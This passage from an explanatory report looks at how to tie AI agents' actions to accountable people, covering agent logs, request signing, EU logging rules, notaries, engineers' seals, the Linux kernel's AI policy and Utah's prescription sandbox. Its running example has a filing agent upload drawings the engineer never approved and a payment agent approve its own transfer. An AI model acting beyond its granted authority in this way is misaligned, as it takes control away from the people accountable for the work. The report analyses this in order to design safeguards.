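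Sharif's format is closer to something a programmer could use today. It has 11 mandatory fields, including the agent's version, the action, the outcome and the hash of the previous entry. Sharif estimates that hashing and signing take about two milliseconds per entry, and that an agent making 10,000 entries a day would need at most 7.2 gigabytes of storage a year. Processing time and storage are therefore poor reasons for not keeping such a log.

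But none of the mandatory fields identifies the person who approved the act. An optional field records a human who intervened, preferably by pseudonym or role. The optional signature uses the agent's own key, which is a weakness if the agent or its operator is under suspicion. In Sharif's worked example, a payment agent transfers £500 and closes its session in 1.21 seconds. One of the six log entries records a decision to "approve", which the agent made itself with a stated confidence of 0.97. An investigator could trace the payment to the agent and its company, but not to a person.

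Kuehlewind and Birkholz start from the link that Sharif leaves optional. Their four types of record cover interactions with users, actions, delegations and changes in authority, and a shared identifier connects the records that belong to the same job. In one example, a user's approval adds permission to write to a calendar, and the record identifies the user. The same structure could connect the engineer's 13:40 signature in the permit example to the files it covered. But programmers can't yet build compatible systems from this structure, because its field names are placeholders. A practical standard could combine Kuehlewind and Birkholz's separate sources of evidence with Sharif's level of detail.

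### Few agents sign their requests

The city's 14:12 entry is stronger evidence if the filing agent signed its upload. Without a signature, the portal may have only a network address and the sender's own description of its software, which anyone can fake.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents, with information up to 31 December 2025. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests, the result Dalugoda cited. Seven agents published stable identifying text and network addresses that a website could check. Six used text and addresses that made their traffic look like a person browsing with Chrome.

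Records for the agents' own users were also uneven. Ten agents provided detailed traces of their actions, and six showed summarised reasoning without a detailed record of the tools they used. For 12, Staufer and colleagues found no usage monitoring or only a notice when a user reached a limit. They relied on public information and correspondence with developers and did not test the agents, so some companies may keep logs that are missing from the index. However, a website can't verify a signature unless it can find the matching public key.

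The count is almost a year old, and work on a common method has continued. In September 2026 the standards body's Web Bot Auth working group published *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google (2026). It specifies how websites can find the public keys they need to check signed requests. The city would still need a delegation record to identify the engineer.

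### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires logging for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* gives the text of the main duty, which is that these systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on the market, and monitor its operation.

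Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system (compliance guide, *Record Keeping*).

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the change took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the original deadline in August. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* lists the new dates:

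- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I

The amended Article 113 postpones all the high-risk requirements, so Articles 19 and 26 follow the same timetable. Sharif's draft still gives the old date of August 2026.

The Act would help little with the permit investigation even after these dates. An agent that files drawings for a private firm is probably not high-risk. Even if it were, Article 12 would not generally require the log to name whoever approved an upload. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* describes the exception, which is that logs for remote biometric identification must identify the people who verified the results. Sharif's compliance checklist presents this duty as if it applied to high-risk systems in general. Six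 months is also a short time to keep logs about a building, since a weak beam might not cause trouble for years.

### A log that names people is personal data

A record that can be traced to the engineer is personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It can show when she works, how quickly she approves drawings and which clients she serves. Shi and DiFranzo warn that detailed logs can expose workers' actions and private records to developers and auditors who don't need them. Only nine of the 63 public artifacts they examined clearly addressed privacy or surveillance. They recommend limiting who can see a log, for what purpose and for how long, and giving each reader only the evidence needed for the dispute.

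Linking records across organisations adds to the problem, because the identifier that connects the firm's entries to the city's can also connect the engineer's activity across other services. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest using different identifiers for different services, or encrypting them so that only an auditor can read them. They also suggest registering only hashes of conversations in the transparency log. Even then, the receipt reveals that something happened at a particular time.

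Someone could guess a hashed name from a staff list, as they could guess the orders in AP2, so hashing doesn't necessarily make a name anonymous. Sharif accepts that hashed entries may contain personal data and provides for deleting them. A "tombstone" replaces the entry's content but keeps its number, its time and its link to the previous entry. Because the content has changed, the next entry's hash no longer matches, so the tombstone also stores the original hash and the checking software accepts the break.

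This creates a new way to tamper with the log. Someone at the firm could replace the 13:55 entry with a tombstone and cite a privacy request, and the log would still pass verification. The investigator would see that an entry was missing, but not that it recorded the smaller beam. To make this harder, the firm could require a second person to sign each deletion and record that approval as a new entry in the chain.

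It is better to keep the engineer's name out of the chain from the start. The log would refer to her by a random code, as HDP allows, and a separate, restricted table would link the code to her name. Deleting her row would leave every hash intact, but the log could no longer be used to identify her, so the firm should keep the row for as long as the city might need to question her about the drawings. The GDPR partly allows this, because the right to erasure has exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims. The firm would still have to justify how long it keeps her name, and keeping it for six months for routine fee payments is easier to justify than keeping it for decades for everything she approved.

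## What a notary adds and whether an agent can use it

The records of Thursday's filing show that someone used the engineer's key at 13:40, but nobody was with her when she signed. A notary would have been there to meet her, check who she was and certify what happened, so that a stranger could rely on the signature later. Agent systems already have digital versions of most of a notary's tools, but not of the meeting.

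### A notarial act in the United States

Suppose the city wants a notarised letter in which the owner of the house authorises the engineer to apply for the permit. The owner and the notary go through these steps:

1. **Personal appearance.** The owner comes before the notary. The standards of NASS (2023), the association of US secretaries of state, require the two to be close enough to see, hear and communicate with each other and to exchange identification.
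2. **Proof of identity.** The notary examines her government-issued ID, unless the notary knows her personally or can rely on a credible witness.
3. **Willingness and awareness.** The notary looks for signs that she doesn't know what she is signing or that someone is pressuring her.
4. **Signature.** She signs the letter. For some notarial acts, she can instead confirm that a signature already on it is hers.
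5. **Certificate and seal.** The notary completes a certificate stating, for example, that she appeared on this date in this county. The notary then signs it and adds a seal showing the notary's name and commission, which is the state's appointment.
6. **Journal.** The notary enters the act in a sequential journal. California requires one and, for certain documents, the signer's thumbprint, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1977 (Irwin)* (2026).

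The notary can stop the process at any step. Section 8(b) of the Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Law on Notarial Acts* (2018), a model statute, allows a notary to refuse any notarial act unless another law forbids the refusal. According to NASS (2026), 24 states and the District of Columbia have enacted this clause.

The certificate covers the signing, not the contents of the letter, so the notarisation would still be valid if the owner had given the wrong address. A US notary who isn't a lawyer generally can't advise her about the letter. A North Dakota statute reproduced by Counsel Stack requires such notaries to state in their advertisements that they may not draft legal records or give legal advice.

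Every state requires signers to appear in person before the notary, and most lawsuits against notaries involve a signer who didn't, according to the National Notary Association's *Personal Appearance*. In two of its examples, a notary put a genuine seal on a document without requiring the named signer to appear. In one, an employee forged a parent's signature on a deed, had his boss, who was a notary, notarise it, and then took out a large loan on the property. In the other, a caregiver got an elderly man to sign a power of attorney and had it notarised without his presence or knowledge. He lost his life savings.

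Such lapses continue. The National Notary Association's *Conference discusses AI, notarization errors and disability laws affecting Notaries in 2025* (2025) lists errors that state officials found in documents for use abroad, including absent signers, missing seals and wrong certificates. Officials check these documents unusually closely, so similar errors in other documents may go unnoticed.

### Remote online notarisation

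In remote online notarisation, a live video call replaces the physical meeting. Virginia was the first state to allow it, in 2011. By 2023, 45 states and Washington, D.C. had authorised it, some of them only through emergency measures.

Utah's current statute, the Utah Legislature's *Remote notarization procedures* (2026), took effect on 6 May 2026. It requires the notary to hold a separate certification and to be in Utah during the session. If the notary doesn't know the signer personally, the two must be able to see and hear each other at the same time. The signer must also send an image of her ID that is clear enough to establish her identity. The notary records every session and stores the recording. A lawful session satisfies any Utah law that requires a person to appear before a notary.

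The recording is an advantage over a meeting in an office, because an investigator can watch how the owner behaved if she later says that she was confused or under pressure. But the recording may not show somebody standing behind the camera.

According to NASS, remote identity checks can also use services that compare an ID with public or private data, and quizzes based on such data. An AI agent with access to its owner's email and bank records could probably answer many of the quiz questions, so correct answers are weak evidence that the owner is present.

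The video itself may not remain reliable either. The California Senate Judiciary Committee notes that software can already put another person's face on a caller in Zoom or Teams, and questions how long a video session can count as equivalent to meeting in person. California has until 2030 to finish the computer system its notaries need before they can work remotely. By contrast, an Alabama law effective from 1 October 2026 prohibits remote notarisation of deeds in certain property sales, according to the Pennsylvania Association of Notaries' *Bill Tracking Report* (2026).

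### What a civil-law notary also does

In much of Europe and Latin America, a notary is a trained lawyer who holds a public office. The International Union of Notaries (UINL), which represents this profession, adopted a non-binding model code, the *International Code of Notariat*, in May 2025. Under the code, the notary draws up the document, gives impartial advice, and reads out and explains the contents before anyone signs. According to a UINL guide quoted by Tododisca, in every notarial act the notary also checks legality and judges the parties' capacity and understanding.

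The difference would matter if the owner's letter also gave the engineer power to sell the house. An American notary could properly notarise the letter without discussing that clause, but a civil-law notary would have to explain the clause to the owner and be satisfied that she understood it. The civil-law procedure comes closer than any other signing procedure discussed so far to testing whether the signatory understood the act and could have refused it.

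The model code also protects the notary's independence. Notaries may not draw up documents for themselves, their partners or close relatives, and no superior can tell them whether to proceed. They are personally liable for damage they cause by breaching their duties, and for their employees' faults at work. A notary who commits fraud in a public document faces criminal penalties.

American notaries can be much closer to the parties, like the boss who notarised his employee's forged deed. An Indiana bill introduced in January 2026 would have barred notaries from acting in any transaction where they were an officer, manager or other agent of a party.

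### Which parts have a counterpart in agent systems

| Part of a notarial act | Closest counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Journal | Tamper-evident log | The notary keeps the journal, while the firm running the agent often keeps the log |
| Seal and signature | Digital signature with a certificate | The notary's signature also supports a statement about what the notary saw |
| Identity check | Strong login | A login tests a PIN, device or fingerprint, while a notary looks at the person |
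| Certificate | Signed mandate or receipt | A witness makes the certificate, while a party to the transaction usually makes the mandate or receipt |
| Observation of the signer | None | No independent person watches her approve |
| Refusal | Policy engine that blocks an action | The engine applies rules that its operator wrote and can change |

NASS treats a notary's electronic signature as reliable if it is unique to the notary, can be independently verified, is under the notary's sole control and is attached to the document in a way that reveals any changes. The EU's requirements for an advanced electronic signature are very similar, so better cryptography would not turn an agent's log into a notarial act.

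Agent systems lack an independent third party who observes the signer and can refuse to proceed. A qualified trust service provider is independent of the engineer's firm, but it checks her identity to issue the certificate and doesn't watch her sign each set of drawings. AP2's trusted surface shows a buyer the order, but nobody judges whether she understands it. The policy engine in the permit example could refuse a $350 payment, but it couldn't refuse on the grounds that the engineer seemed confused.

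A notary's independence has limits too, because refusing to notarize can cost the notary money. The California bill, AB 1977, would bar notaries from charging a fee for a remote session until they complete the notarization. A notary who ended a session because of suspected fraud or coercion could still recover the cost of the video platform, but would give up the fee.

### Can an agent appear as the signer?

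An agent can write the owner's letter, book the appointment and send the file to the notary, but it can't appear in her place. NASS defines the signer who appears before the notary as an "individual", although its definition of a "person" also includes companies, so a company has to send a human.

Giving the agent the owner's signing key doesn't solve this, because under the same standards a notary may never identify an absent signer merely by recognising her electronic signature or having software authenticate it. Even a qualified signature would not replace her appearing before the notary.

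The agent could generate a convincing video of the owner and join the call as her. This would be unacceptable even with her permission, because the notary would certify that she had appeared when she hadn't. The notary also couldn't see whether she was willing.

The UINL code allows a person to appear through a representative unless the law provides otherwise, so the owner could perhaps send her brother with a power of attorney. She could send software only if the law accepted software as a representative, and this requirement is also the main difficulty with notarising an agent's authority.

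### Can an agent perform the notary's role?

NASS defines a notary as an individual commissioned by the state and allows only that individual to control the passwords, PINs and devices for the electronic seal. A notary who gave them to an agent would break this rule, even if the agent used the seal only when told to. The UINL code goes further and calls for a notary to have a law degree, pass a professional examination and receive a public appointment.

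Software can still do part of the work. Under the code, others may write a document at the notary's direction, which leaves room for an AI draft. The Council of the Notariats of the European Union (CNUE), which represents 22 national notarial professions, encourages such assistance. Its *AI Handbook for European Notaries* (2025) suggests using AI to draft routine documents, find missing clauses, summarise long files and help compare a client's face with an ID. The notary has to check the results.

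The handbook suggests using emotion-recognition software to detect whether a client is under pressure during a video session. Checking for pressure is the part of a notary's job that agent systems lack. The software would help with it, but the notary would still have to decide whether a nervous client was being coerced or was only uneasy about signing. The handbook notes that the EU AI Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk where it doesn't prohibit it.

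CNUE concludes that the core of notarial work "cannot and should not be replaced by AI". The "cannot" is less well supported, because it relies on information available up to 17 February 2025, including the view that AI systems can't put things into context or be creative, and models have improved greatly since. The "should not" is better supported, because a notary is independent of the client, is personally liable for mistakes and can lose the right to practise. A program would have none of these attributes, even if it judged people's understanding perfectly. A state could create an office for an independent company that runs such a program and answers for its errors, but the company would then be accountable, not the agent.

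The UINL's president, David Figueroa Márquez, takes a similar position to CNUE. He told Carrascosa in the interview *Los notarios somos garantes de la legalidad, pero también de la ética* that AI could make notaries more efficient but would never replace their prudence or ethical responsibility. Both organisations represent notaries, who have a financial interest in this conclusion.

The National Notary Association has advised against relying on AI for answers about notary law. Several states told the 2025 conference that notaries and members of the public had acted on incorrect AI answers. One state rejected training coursework written entirely by AI because it misstated the state's law.

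Regulators have so far mostly identified the problem. In a January 2026 presentation, NASS warned that AI could compromise a notary's personal judgement and that existing laws may not adequately cover AI's role in notarisation. It called for training and clear regulations but did not propose wording for those regulations.

### Notarising an agent's authority once

A notary could be more useful at the start of a delegation chain. Suppose the engineer writes, "The planning agent that holds this public key may file drawings for the Elm Street extension and spend at most $500 until 31 March." She signs this grant before a notary on Monday, and the agent presents the notarised file to the city on Thursday.

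The city would then have evidence from outside her firm that she granted the authority, which a token from her employer's login server can't provide. That evidence helps establish whether the record identifies her and whether she granted the authority, which are the first two tests of a link between an act and a person.

Notarization does much less for the third test, whether the record covers this particular act. The notary saw her sign one document on Monday and knows nothing about the drawings that the agent uploads on Thursday. If the agent files drawings 50 times before 31 March, all 50 filings rely on the same meeting. The certificate also can't show whether she withdrew the grant on Tuesday, so the city needs another way to check for revocation.

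The notary would not normally check the public key either. If the planning agent prepared the document and inserted another agent's key, the engineer could willingly sign a grant to the wrong program. The notarisation would still be correct, because she did appear and sign. To catch the substitution, she would have to compare the key in the document with one she had obtained separately.

#### Whether software can hold a power of attorney

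A notarised grant of this kind looks like a power of attorney. American law often calls the recipient an attorney-in-fact, who doesn't have to be a lawyer. Rosenbacke and colleagues compared their register of agents with powers of attorney. The comparison works well for purpose, limits and expiry, but not for who can receive the authority.

The Iowa Legislature's *Iowa Uniform Power of Attorney Act* defines the recipient of a power of attorney, also called an attorney-in-fact, as "a person granted authority to act for a principal". The definition also covers a person to whom the recipient delegates that authority. Utah LexGraph's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* uses the same words. In American statutes, a person is usually a human being or a legal entity such as a company, and an AI agent is neither. Software therefore probably can't be an attorney-in-fact under these acts, though this is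 a reading of the definition, not a court ruling.

The planning agent can still order a soil survey without a power of attorney, because US contract law doesn't require an electronic agent to be a person. The notarised grant would then be good evidence that the engineer had used the agent for that purpose.

The grant would not help with an act that requires a representative to appear. If the owner were selling the house while abroad, her AI agent could not go to the notary and sign the deed for her. In civil-law countries, she would probably have to see a notary before a human representative could sign for her, because the power of attorney for such a sale may have to be in notarial form, as the UINL code recognises.

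She could instead give the power of attorney to a person or company that uses an AI agent for the work. The recipient would then be legally recognised, and the city would know whom to question. But it is uncertain how much of the decision the recipient may leave to software, since the acts' definition mentions delegation only to another person. If her brother holds the power and reads each document before signing, he is plainly acting as her representative. If he lets the agent choose what to file and never looks, the notarised power of attorney puts his name on the record, but nobody checks the filing.

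## How professional seals apply to work done by AI

An engineer's seal covers the contents of a document, unlike a notary's seal, which covers only the signing. If an engineer seals drawings that specify an undersized beam, she is accountable for the beam even if an AI agent chose it.

### What an engineer's seal asserts

A professional seal is a stamp by which a licensed engineer or architect takes responsibility for a document and makes a claim about how it was produced. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), cites a state rule that an engineer may seal a document only if she was in responsible charge of the work, meaning that she directly controlled and personally supervised it. An engineer who has only just opened a set of drawings can promise to answer for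 them, but she can't truthfully claim to have been in charge of the work.

Training slides from the state's transport department, NCDOT (2026), summarise the rule. The engineer must:

- directly control and supervise the work;
- have full professional knowledge of it;
- use her authority to review, change, reject or approve it, both in progress and at the end;
- know the project's scope, needs and limitations;
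- be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions.

The duties attached to a professional seal come close to meeting the hardest test for linking an act to a person, which is whether the person understood the act and could have refused it. A program can't check this from a signature, but a licensing board can ask an engineer why she chose a particular beam.

In *Regulation in the AI Era*, Raybon (2025), the executive director of Florida's engineering board, asks whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" what an algorithm has produced, and calls stamping drawings without meaningful oversight a legal and ethical risk. According to the same newsletter, in the year to June 2025 the board processed 192 complaints about engineering practice, issued 17 final orders, suspended two licences and revoked none. Engineers renewed 41,603 licences that year, so most will rarely, if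 ever, have to defend a seal.

A seal is also easy to copy. The Maryland State Board for Professional Engineers' notice *ATTN: Professional Engineers* warns of fraudulent use of seals and registration numbers, and recommends contacting the named professionals to verify their involvement. An agent with an image file of the engineer's seal could put it on any drawing, so the city also needs her digital signature over the file.

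### Why a review at the end may not be enough

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) defines responsible charge as active engagement "from conception to completion". Its definition explicitly excludes an engineer who reviews finished drawings without taking part in the design.

One reason for this is that a reviewer sees only what is on the sheet, where nothing marks a missing safety feature. Someone who helped set the requirements is more likely to notice the omission. It is also easier to refuse early. An engineer can reject a framing layout on the first day with little disruption, but if she rejects forty finished sheets an hour before the filing deadline, her firm may lose the client.

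#### The ethics case on AI-drafted plans

NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice* (2025) describes how the society's Board of Ethical Review applied the definition to AI. A client hired "Engineer A", an experienced environmental engineer, to write a report on a contaminant and to prepare plans and specifications for changing the groundwater infrastructure at a site. The report included an analysis of groundwater data from the site, which Engineer A had observed for over a year. The mentor who used to review Engineer A's drafts had retired, so Engineer A used AI for both jobs. The drafting software was new to the market, and Engineer A had never used it.

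Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for phrases that the software might have copied. Engineer A gave the plans only a cursory review and made some adjustments for the site. The client found the report satisfactory, though it read as if two people had written it. The plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

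The board reached different conclusions on the two documents:

- **The report** was partly ethical. Engineer A was competent and had kept it under their direction and control, much as if an intern had written the first draft. But Engineer A had put the client's private information into the AI software without permission and left out necessary technical citations.
- **The plans** were unethical, although using AI to draft them was not wrong in itself. Engineer A had failed to maintain responsible charge. The board held that AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as human work, and that an engineer should set the constraints, challenge the output and understand it before accepting it.

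The board drew on two older cases. In one, from 1990, it allowed engineers to seal documents made with computer-assisted design software. In the other, it criticised an engineer who bought a design program on CD-ROM and began offering services in a field they had no experience in. It objected to the use of software in place of engineering judgement.

The opinion is inconsistent about disclosure. Its discussion states that AI shaped the documents enough to warrant disclosure under the society's code, but its conclusion finds no professional or ethical duty to disclose unless the contract requires it, and recommends only that disclosure be considered.

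The approval of the report is also hard to reconcile with the society's own definition, because Engineer A checked most of the text after the software had written it. The report was probably approved because Engineer A had gathered the inputs, directed the revisions and knew the site. If so, an engineer can be involved from the beginning without drafting anything. The case doesn't settle whether a very thorough final review could have justified sealing the plans, because Engineer A's review was poor as well as late.

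### What state boards ask of engineers who use AI

NSPE is a professional society and can't take away a licence. In the United States that power belongs to the states, which have given different advice.

In its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024), the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors concluded that existing rules were adequate and treated AI like any other software. North Carolina issued guidelines in July 2025. In January 2026, the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent licensees a position statement from NCEES, the national council of state licensing boards, and noted that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule (*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying*, 2026). Utah's statute on sealing, reproduced by Counsel Stack, doesn't mention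 AI.

| | Legal status | What it asks before an engineer seals the work |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Advisory opinion | Review the output for completeness, accuracy and consistency with accepted engineering principles |
| North Carolina | Board guidelines | Keep direct control, oversee all data inputs and be able to reproduce the output without AI |
| NCEES statement sent out by Idaho | Not Idaho law | Check the output independently and document methods, data sources and assumptions |
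| Utah | Statute | Depends on who prepared the work; a thorough review is enough in some cases |

North Carolina's guidelines are the most demanding. Engineers may give an AI system only data that a licensee has verified as accurate and complete, and nobody may change the data without the engineer's knowledge. Engineers must also keep records of the inputs, the processing methods, their assessments of the AI tool and how they validated the results. Texas and North Carolina advise against using AI on projects outside an engineer's established competence.

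The guidelines require an engineer to be able to reproduce the output. NCDOT's summary of the underlying rule mentions knowledge, control and the ability to answer questions, but not reproduction. An engineer accused of breaking the rule could therefore argue that she met it without being able to reproduce the output.

According to the trade publication Building Enclosure, NCARB, the national registration council for architects, similarly holds that architects remain accountable for everything under their seal. NCARB also plans to reassess what should be involved in what architects call "responsible control".

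#### Utah's rule on work prepared by others

Utah's statute sets different conditions depending on who prepared a plan, and an AI agent doesn't fit neatly into any of its categories:

- **The engineer personally.** This would cover AI if it is only her tool, as a calculator is. The argument gets weaker as the agent makes more of the design decisions.
- **An employee, subordinate, associate or drafter.** A licensee must have supervised the work, so a review at the end isn't enough.
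- **Another licensed engineer or architect.** A thorough review and any necessary corrections are enough, but an AI agent has no licence.
- **"A person exempt from licensure".** A thorough review and corrections are again enough. An AI agent needs no licence, but it probably isn't a "person" either, just as it probably can't hold a power of attorney.

The exemption for unlicensed people could lead to an odd result. An engineer could perhaps seal drawings that an exempt person prepared with an AI agent, provided she reviewed them thoroughly. She couldn't use that route if she had run the same agent herself, although she would know more about how the drawings were made. This is a reading of the statute's wording, not a ruling. Utah's land surveyors have no review route and may seal only work that they prepared themselves or that a surveyor supervised.

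### Should an engineer have to be able to reproduce the design?

For a single beam, reproducing the result takes two lines. Suppose the beam in the house extension spans 16 feet, rests on a support at each end and carries an even load of 1,000 pounds per foot. The greatest bending moment, which measures how hard the load bends the beam, is the load times the span squared, divided by 8:

- 1,000 × 16² / 8 = 32,000 pound-feet, or 384,000 pound-inches

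If the steel can safely take a stress of 30,000 pounds per square inch, the beam needs a section modulus (a measure of how well its shape resists bending) of at least:

- 384,000 / 30,000 = 12.8 cubic inches

A beam with a section modulus of 10 cubic inches would be under a stress of 38,400 pounds per square inch, so it is too small. A real design needs further checks, such as how far the beam sags, but an engineer can also do those without AI.

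Suppose an AI tool compares 10,000 framing layouts and picks the one that uses the least steel. The engineer couldn't repeat that search by hand, and she would probably arrive at a different layout if she designed the frame herself. But she could check the chosen layout with conventional structural software, because checking a design is much easier than finding the best one.

Whether she could seal this layout in North Carolina depends on what "reproducing the output" means. If she must be able to arrive at the same layout, the guidelines would rule out the tools that are most useful because they find designs people would miss. They would also rule out many language models, which can give different answers to the same request. If she only needs to be able to design an adequate frame herself and confirm the numbers in this one, she can use the tool. The guidelines don't specify which meaning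 applies, but the wording "capable of reproducing" suggests that she doesn't have to redo everything.

There is a good case for requiring at least that much. An engineer who couldn't have designed the frame has no standard of her own to judge it by. She may confirm that every beam on the drawings is strong enough but miss that the design lacks a brace. Engineer A overlooked this kind of omission. If she can neither produce the design nor explain it, her seal identifies who is responsible but gives the city no reason to think the building is safe.

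But engineers already seal results from structural software that nobody could calculate by hand, and the ethics board accepted computer-assisted design in 1990. A strict rule could also make buildings less safe if it kept engineers from using a tool that finds errors they would miss.

The independent check in the NCEES statement is a better requirement for tools that search through designs, but only if the engineer starts from her own list of loads and code requirements. If she takes the list from the AI's output, she will probably repeat its omissions.

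#### A framework for complaints about AI

The June 2026 issue of NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026) contains a framework for judging such cases, by Chantell Cornett. She is a doctoral candidate in structural and construction engineering and a public member of Arizona's licensing board, but not a licensed engineer. The framework is her own, and the journal notes that its articles don't necessarily reflect NCEES policy. It has four principles:

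1. AI is a tool, and both the choice of tool and its use matter.
2. The technology is moving faster than the law, so investigators should expect inconsistent guidance.
3. Safeguards such as governance, training and oversight are the main work, not an obstacle to it.
4. Administrative tasks are the safest place to start.

Cornett argues that an investigator should ask whether AI was the right tool, used in the right way, under appropriate professional oversight, by someone who accepts full responsibility for the output. Asking this instead of whether the engineer used AI would keep a board from punishing AI use itself. But the framework doesn't define appropriate oversight, which Texas and North Carolina describe differently.

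Administrative tasks include scheduling, summaries and routine correspondence. Filing a permit looks similar, unlike calculating a beam, but in the permit example the filing agent also did damage by uploading drawings the engineer had never approved. So an administrative agent that handles sealed documents needs tighter limits than one that books meetings.

### The Linux kernel's sign-off rule

Programmers have no licensing board, but some attest to their work in a similar way. Thousands of people contribute changes, called patches, to the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Each patch must carry a line reading "Signed-off-by" followed by a person's name and email address.

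With that line, the contributor agrees to the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement about where the code came from. The contributor certifies that one of these is true:

- they wrote the code, at least in part, and have the right to submit it under the stated open-source licence;
- it builds on earlier work whose licence allows them to submit it;
- someone else who certified the same gave it to them, and they have not changed it.

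They also accept that the project will keep a public record of the contribution and the sign-off indefinitely.

The certificate doesn't state that the code works, or that the contributor tested or understood it, so a serious bug doesn't make the certificate false. In this respect, a sign-off is closer to a notary's certificate than to an engineer's seal.

The Linux kernel's AI policy adds some of what is missing. *AI Coding Assistants* states that "AI agents MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags", because only humans can legally certify the certificate of origin. The person who submits a patch must review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. An assistant used to find and fix bugs must also build and verify each fix, report what it could not test, and never send anything itself. Under that last rule, the filing agent could prepare the permit application but not upload it.

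The kernel's policy calls for review before submission rather than control throughout the work, so it is closer to Texas's opinion than to North Carolina's guidelines. Its penalties are also weaker than those for engineers. Maintainers, who run parts of the kernel, can refuse a careless contributor's patches, but programmers have no licence that can be suspended.

#### Why the kernel dropped its AI label

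The policy also used to require disclosure. *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (It's FOSS, 2026) reported in April that patches made with AI help had to carry an "Assisted-by" line naming the tool and model version. Other projects were stricter. Gentoo had banned AI-generated contributions in 2024, and NetBSD required written approval for them.

On 1 July, the kernel developer Christian Brauner objected that the line gave AI companies free advertising and that most people outside the core group ignored it (Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*). He proposed the shorter "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model), which the Linux kernel documentation then adopted. Corbet (2026) replied that the project had wanted model names so that developers could find the affected code if a court ruled against a model on copyright, or if a model tended to produce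 a certain kind of security flaw. But only 706 changes in the latest test version had the line, about 5% of the total, and Corbet argued for either enforcing the rule or dropping it.

By October the share had reached about 10% of 18,533 changes, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), though developers believed AI use was much more common. Sasha Levin, who had pushed for a written policy, proposed removing the requirement. Another developer, Laurent Pinchart, argued that clear expectations are useful even if some people ignore them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, answered that developers' understanding of their code matters, not which tools they use. By November the documentation no longer included the requirement.

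The sign-off and "Assisted-by" lines fared differently partly because a maintainer can see when a sign-off is missing and refuse the patch. When "Assisted-by" is missing, the contributor may have used no AI or may not have disclosed it, and the maintainer can't tell which. An AI disclosure line on engineering drawings would have the same weakness.

Maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a personal blog post, quotes a report that maintainers suggested explaining this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. That helps during review, but anyone tracing a bug years later would have to search old emails. The post objects that nobody will easily be able to tell whether AI-generated code caused a defect.

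Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reports that the Linux kernel project now also uses AI to review patches, running several leading models on each one to filter out false findings. As models write and review more of the code, it matters more whether the person who signs off has read it, and the certificate of origin has never covered whether they have.

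### Could the engineer seal the permit drawings?

She could not have sealed the drawings that the city received. The calculation agent produced version e09a, with the smaller beam, after she signed version 7c1e, and the log contains no approval of e09a. If the firm's software had copied her seal onto the new sheets, the seal would have been false in every state discussed here, because none of them lets an engineer take responsibility for a design she has neither directed nor reviewed.

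Version 7c1e is harder to judge. The calculation agent returned it at 13:10 and she signed it at 13:40, so she had at most 45 seconds on average for each of the 40 sheets. Whether that was enough depends on what she had done before.

If she had chosen the structural layout herself, set the loads, checked the soil data and sent back two earlier versions, she would know the design well, and half an hour could be enough to confirm the final changes. She could probably seal it in any of these states, though in North Carolina she would also have to be able to reproduce the results without AI.

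If she had instead typed "get the permit done" and first seen the structure at 13:10, she would not have been in responsible charge under North Carolina's rule or NSPE's definition. Texas's opinion focuses on review, but 45 seconds a sheet is hardly enough time to check that a design is complete and accurate. In Utah, she would have to argue that she had personally prepared the drawings, even though they were made before she saw them.

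A delegation chain would add little to her defence. It proves that she let the planning agent act for her, but not that she supervised its work. It could even count against her, because the log records that the planning agent, not she, requested the calculations.

The log could help the engineer more if it also covered her design work, including the loads she entered, the versions she rejected and her reasons. These records would be evidence that she used her authority to change the work. Under North Carolina's guidelines, engineers should already keep records that support a claim of responsible charge, and a log with outside timestamps would be hard to fake after a complaint.

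The log still couldn't show that the engineer had full professional knowledge of the design. To establish that, the board would have to question her, perhaps by asking what load the beam carries and why she chose that size. An engineer who had done the work could answer and use the log to support her account. If she had only clicked "approve", the log would show when she did so.

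## What Utah did when no professional signs the prescription

A licensing board can question an engineer about a beam because she was supposed to have supervised its design. Utah has tried an arrangement for prescription renewals in which the named professional may know nothing about the individual case. An AI system from Doctronic has handled renewals there since January 2026. Physicians review its early decisions, but the plan is for it to issue most later renewals without a physician reviewing them first.

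### What the state waived

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite its title, the parties signed it in October 2025. The office runs a regulatory sandbox, which lets the state set aside particular rules for one company for a limited time. Doctronic got 12 months and these waivers:

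- Its AI may authorise a pharmacist to renew a Utah resident's existing prescription.
- The state's Division of Professional Licensing won't take action against this as unlawful conduct, a category that includes practising without a licence.
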